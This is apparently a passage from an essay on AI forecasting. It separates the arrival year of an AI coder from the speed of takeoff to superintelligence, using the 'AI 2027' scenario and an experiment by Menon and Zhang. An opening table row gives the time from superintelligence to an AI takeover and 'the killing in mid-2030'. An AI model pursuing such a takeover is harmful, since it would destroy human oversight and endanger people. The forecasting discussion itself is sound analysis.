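| Time until the takeover | Superintelligence to the killing in mid-2030 | About 2½ years |

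A forecaster can change any of these without changing the others. One person might expect an AI coder in 2027 and superintelligence nine months later, while another expects the coder in 2040 and superintelligence two weeks later. The second person expects a much faster takeoff, though a newspaper would probably describe them as having slower timelines. In that second forecast, governments would have more time to prepare before the coder arrives but far less time to react afterwards. The experiment by Menon and Zhang varied only the arrival year, so we can't use it to predict how people would respond to a shorter takeoff.

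Readers can understandably confuse a later start with a slower takeoff, because a slower pace can cause both. Suppose an AI coder arrives in February 2029, 23 months later than in *AI 2027*. Events may have moved at half the scenario's speed since its publication. In that case, takeoff should also take twice as long, and superintelligence would arrive 18 months after the coder, in August 2030. Alternatively, AI research may have stalled for 23 months and then followed the original timeline, in which case superintelligence would arrive nine months after the coder, in November 2029.

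Before February 2029, a headline about a delay would fit equally well whether research had simply been stuck or everything had moved at half speed. If research had been stuck, a revised scenario could keep the monthly steps and move every date 23 months later, but at half speed each monthly entry would have to cover two months.
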